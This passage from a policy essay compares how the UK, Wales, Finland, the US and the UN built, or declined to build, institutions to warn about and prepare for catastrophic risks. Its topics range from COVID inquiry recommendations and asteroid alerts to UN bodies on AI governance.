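Some witnesses preferred a minister for resilience. Oliver Letwin, who had once held much of that responsibility in the cabinet, told the committee that any such minister would be "starved of funds" because they would be too junior to make the Treasury pay for something that wasn't happening yet when there were current problems to deal with. The Treasury could also underfund an independent office, so the committee proposed a spending target for resilience, based on the capabilities that the office judged necessary. Without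 the target, the office could embarrass ministers but would have little influence over their budgets.

The committee also blamed the Treasury's discount rate for favouring short-term gains, but the rate is only part of the explanation. At the standard British rate of 3.5 percent, a benefit 30 years away keeps about 36 percent of its value, so a measure that returned £4 for every £1 spent would still be worth more than it cost. Ministers who reject such a measure are probably responding more to this year's budget than to the discount rate.

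Ministers replied in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). They agreed with "the principle" of stronger accountability, but postponed any decision on the office and the chief risk officer until an internal review and the COVID-19 inquiry had reported. They accepted the recommendation to restore the cabinet subcommittee and had already created a replacement. They promised only further work on funding.

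Their main argument against a new body was that it might weaken the accountability of the departments that manage each risk. That worry is reasonable if the office takes over planning, since a department could then blame it for failures, but much weaker if the office only checks other people's plans. The National Audit Office has examined government spending for decades, and ministers are still responsible for what they spend.

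In the January 2023 debate, a minister said the government had instead created a resilience directorate for long-term planning and a separate unit to run the response to crises (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). Separating the two may keep emergencies from taking up the planners' time. But both units are in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government's work, so neither can provide the outside criticism the committee had wanted.

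### The COVID-19 inquiry and what exists in 2026

The United Kingdom's COVID-19 inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. Hallett found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, an influenza outbreak, and that too many bodies shared responsibility. One of her ten recommendations was to create an independent statutory body for emergencies that affect the whole of society. It would advise the country's four governments, assess their preparations and recommend what capacity they needed to build. Hallett wanted an interim body within a year, before Parliament had passed the necessary law.

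A statutory basis matters because ministers can close an ordinary advisory office at will but would need Parliament's approval to abolish this one. Hallett's body would still have had no power to enforce its advice.

There is no public sign that it exists. The government tracks its progress on a dashboard, which it updated on November 27, 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025). The day before, it published the Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026), 79 pages of guidance meant to give departments a common baseline for resilience. Hallett had recommended that, for the largest emergencies, the government abolish the lead department system, in which one ministry takes charge of each risk. The guidance shows that ministers still rely on this system, but it doesn't prove that they rejected her recommendation, since lead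 departments could still handle smaller emergencies under it.

The UK also combines cabinet responsibility for resilience with other work. The UK Government's (2026) July report on the first year of its Resilience Action Plan has a foreword by the Security Minister, whose job also includes terrorism and hostile states. That month a member of the Lords called for an independent body "a bit like the Climate Change Committee", according to Westminster Brief's *Defence Readiness Bill*. The Climate Change Committee, which Parliament created in 2008, reports every year on whether the government is meeting its climate targets, and ministers have to reply. It is probably the best British model for a risk office, though resilience has no single number, like tonnes of greenhouse gas, that shows whether the country is on course.

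In November 2026 another House of Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, called the government complacent and the country underprepared. Its report, *Are we ready?*, describes dozens of resilience plans and committees, most of them unconnected, and few plans for several emergencies at once. The committee wants a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a Chief Resilience Officer with the rank of a department's top civil servant, and a yearly statement to Parliament by the prime minister.

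In 2021 the earlier committee had rejected a minister as too weak and asked for an auditor outside government. The new one asks for a minister and a senior official inside government, and the key recommendations in UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) include no independent auditor. An individual witness, Boor, had proposed in *Written evidence (NLR0007)* a permanent office that would set standards and verify that the government and industry met them. Ideally Britain would have both a minister and an auditor, because a minister can win budget arguments that an auditor can't take part in, but is unlikely to publish a list of the government's own failures.

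Cost is not a serious obstacle. The committee estimates that recovering from cyberattacks alone costs £14.7 billion a year. An office of 50 people at £100,000 each would cost £5 million, about 0.03 percent of that.

### Institutions for future generations in Wales and Finland

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Under the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, more than 50 Welsh public bodies, including ministers, councils and health boards, must consider the long-term effects of their decisions and try to prevent problems. The commissioner advises them, reviews how they carry out this duty and makes recommendations. Under a "comply or explain" rule, a body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way of reaching the same aim, and it must publish its response.

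The commissioner can't block a decision or impose a fine, and the courts have done little to enforce the Act. When parents tried to use it against a school closure in 2018, a High Court judge thought its duty was too general and aspirational for an individual to enforce.

The best-known case is the M4 relief road, a motorway planned around the city of Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued that the road would damage the interests of future generations, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019 although a planning inspector had supported building it. How much the Act contributed is unclear, because the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cited the road's cost as well as its environmental harm and might have cancelled it anyway. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales found that the Act had improved some decisions but had not brought about the intended change across the whole public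 sector.

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members come from all the larger parties. Once each parliamentary term, the government presents a report on Finland's long-term future, and the committee writes parliament's reply. It also studies new technologies and advises other committees. It does not control the budget and rarely handles bills.

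The committee's weakness may be useful because members can discuss a problem 30 years away without having to defend their party's position on next week's vote. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, who studied the committee in 2020, found that it looked further ahead than ordinary committees but had limited influence on legislation. Finland's reputation for preparedness owes more to the National Emergency Supply Agency, which keeps reserves of grain, fuel and medical supplies and receives money from a levy on energy.

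Neither institution is a dedicated risk body. The Welsh commissioner spends far more time on transport, housing and health than on supereruptions, and Wales does not control defence. But Congress could apply the Welsh rule to the DHS assessment, requiring each department to accept the findings or explain why it rejects them, without giving DHS any power over other departments.

### Risks that no country can manage alone

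A country can store food and medicine for its own people, but it often depends on other countries to make them. The National Resilience Committee found that Britain imports 80 percent of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China and no longer makes any antibiotics. A national risk office could recommend a stockpile or a factory, but it could not keep Chinese factories open during a pandemic, inspect a foreign laboratory or stop two other countries from fighting a nuclear war. Each country also has a reason to let others pay for protection that everyone shares.

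Some decisions would be illegitimate for one country to make alone. In January 2025 astronomers calculated that an asteroid called 2024 YR4, about 60 metres across, might hit the Earth in 2032. The places at risk lay along a line through northern South America, Africa and South Asia, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026). An attempt to deflect such an asteroid could fall short and move the impact from one country to another, so even if an American agency could launch the spacecraft, it would have no right to make that choice for people in Nigeria or India.

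International cooperation worked well in this case. Governments and space agencies had already agreed that a warning would go out whenever the chance of an impact exceeded 1 percent. On January 29 the chance was 1.3 percent, so an international network of observatories alerted the UN's space office, which notified every member state. Three centres checked the calculations independently. A group of 20 space agencies met to consider a mission and decided it was too early to plan one. As more observations came in, the chance rose to 3.1 percent and then fell to 0.004 percent by February 24.

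The warning was automatic, so no official had to consider whether issuing it would be politically awkward. Automatic warnings are unusually easy to arrange for asteroids, because anyone with a good telescope can check the result and no government is to blame for the orbit. By contrast, a country that reports a leak from its own laboratory can expect accusations and closed borders.

### From the emergency platform to the Pact for the Future

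António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed something similar for every kind of global crisis in *Our Common Agenda*, a report to member states in September 2021. His "emergency platform" would start automatically in any large enough crisis, whether it began with a virus, a cyberattack or an event in space. It would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and charities for as long as the crisis lasted, without becoming a permanent organization.

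Guterres gave more detail in a March 2023 policy brief. The General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, would give the secretary-general standing authority to convene the platform. In a crisis, the secretary-general would consult the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council and the most affected countries before deciding whether to convene it. Participants would commit to specific contributions and be accountable for delivering them.

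Many governments disliked the standing authority. Developing countries in particular feared that, before they had agreed, a secretary-general could declare a crisis and assemble powerful countries and companies to deal with it. Others thought the platform would intrude on the Security Council's role or duplicate the work of the World Health Organization (WHO). Some wanted assurance that nobody would use a "global shock" as a reason to interfere in their internal affairs.

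The plan gave the UN no power to send troops or override national laws, so the strongest claims about sovereignty were exaggerated. But a declared emergency can harm the country at its centre. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted flights from southern Africa within days. A government could therefore reasonably want a say before anyone announced a global crisis on its territory.

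World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a political declaration without legal force, on September 22, 2024. In the part on "complex global shocks", they asked the secretary-general to "consider approaches" to a stronger UN response, "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states. The text no longer included the automatic start or the standing authority. Russia still objected and proposed a last-minute amendment on non-interference in domestic affairs. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it.

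The practical loss is smaller than the change in wording suggests. Secretaries-general can already invite governments to meet, and in March 2022 Guterres set up a group on food, energy and finance within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The platform would mainly have saved time spent arguing about who should attend and who was in charge, which could matter a great deal in a fast pandemic but very little in a slow famine.

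No emergency platform appears to have been set up since. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and member states will review the Pact in 2028. Governments have gone further on pandemics. In May 2025 they adopted a WHO agreement that will bind the countries that ratify it. It explicitly gives WHO no authority to change national laws or order lockdowns. The United States, which had been WHO's largest funder, left the organization in January 2026.

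### Hazards with escalation potential

The Pact doesn't settle which events are dangerous enough to need a global response. UNDRR, the UN's disaster-reduction office, had already tried to answer that question in 2023. Its researchers took an official list of 302 hazards, reviewed the literature and surveyed experts about which ones could grow into a global catastrophe, using 254 responses. They arrived at ten:

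- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance, in which drugs stop working against infections
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter
- radiation
- infrastructure disruption
- failures of internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

They treated climate change and AI separately, as processes that could create new hazards or make others worse.

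The list is quite different from the one in the 2022 Act. It leaves out asteroids and includes algal blooms, which few scholars of catastrophic risk discuss. This is partly because respondents chose from an existing catalogue, which seemed to contain no hazards related to AI, so the researchers had to add AI themselves. A survey can show what disaster experts worry about, but it doesn't measure which hazards could escalate.

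The researchers' more useful idea is for governments to prepare "circuit-breakers", actions that stop a disaster from spreading even if nobody foresaw how it would begin, because the worst hazards spread by themselves. One example would be a plan to keep food exports moving after a harvest failure. UNDRR can recommend such plans but can't make any country adopt them.

A global body would also need to draw on more of the world than the research does now. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for UNDRR (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), found that authors in the United States and Britain had contributed to 64.8 percent of the English-language literature, and authors in Africa to 1.1 percent. Sundaram and Mani knew of no institution in Asia or Africa devoted explicitly to these risks. Their search missed work in other languages and under other names, so it understates what those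 regions produce. Still, the imbalance helps explain why governments there might suspect that someone else had chosen the priorities.

### Proposals for the UN Charter and for AI

In the 2026 report, the Global Challenges Foundation itself called for closer links between policy fields, renewed respect for international law and more influence for poorer countries. These aims are too general to test, but some of the organizations it works with have specific plans. A UN research centre wants a Future Generations Commissioner for the UN, somewhat like the Welsh one, and the Igarapé Institute is exploring a Global Climate and Nature Council.

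The most ambitious plan is to rewrite the UN Charter. Lopez-Claros and Miller (2026) argue in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* for a review conference under Article 109, which its drafters included in 1945 so that later generations could revise the Charter. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council could call the conference, so no single country could block it. However, all five permanent members would have to ratify any amendment, and each could refuse to give up its veto. A conference might still produce ideas that states could adopt without amending the Charter, but it could also reopen parts of the Charter that now protect weaker countries.

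In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies with modest powers, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is due to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The panel summarizes evidence each year but may not tell governments what to do. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel can work without American support, but most of the leading AI companies are American, and it cannot require them to provide information.

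Both bodies also cover only civilian AI. The Global Challenges Foundation chose military AI as one of its five risks because armed forces are adopting it faster than diplomats can agree on rules. Guterres asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, but states do not appear to have concluded one.

Outside the UN, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led a group of Chinese and foreign experts who examined how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Their study, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, was for the World Internet Conference, an organization based in Beijing. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Sharing information across borders was another clear gap. The group proposed that countries work together on testing, verifying companies' promises and responding to incidents. The study relied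 on public information and left out military uses, so it may have missed secret arrangements. Its proposal on incidents is the most promising because, as in the asteroid network, countries would share warnings but keep control over their response.

### Which powers survived

| Place | Powers adopted | Powers removed or never granted |
|---|---|---|
| United States | DHS assessment, plan for basic needs and national exercise | Presidential committee, review of continuity plans, duty to publish |
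| United Kingdom | Cabinet subcommittee, resilience directorate, crisis unit, guidance for departments | Independent audit, chief risk officer, spending target |
| Wales | Reviews and recommendations that public bodies must follow or answer | Power to block decisions or impose fines |
| Finland | Parliamentary reply to the government's report on the future | Control over budgets and most bills |
| United Nations | Permission to consider better responses to global shocks | Automatic start and standing authority for an emergency platform |

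Governments were willing to let someone study risks, give advice and hold meetings, but much less willing to create a body that could criticize them from outside, commit their money or act before they had agreed. British ministers defended the accountability of departments, and UN members defended their sovereignty. No one has publicly explained why the American committee disappeared. But in all three places, the provisions that were lost would have made it harder for leaders to ignore a warning.

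The Welsh rule and the asteroid warning are partial exceptions. A Welsh council can reject the commissioner's advice if it publicly explains why, so accepting the rule committed it to little in advance. Governments agreed on the 1 percent threshold for asteroids before anyone knew which countries would be in danger, and they only have to share information when it is crossed. A similar threshold for pandemics or AI incidents would be harder to define, but it would require much less of governments than the emergency platform did.
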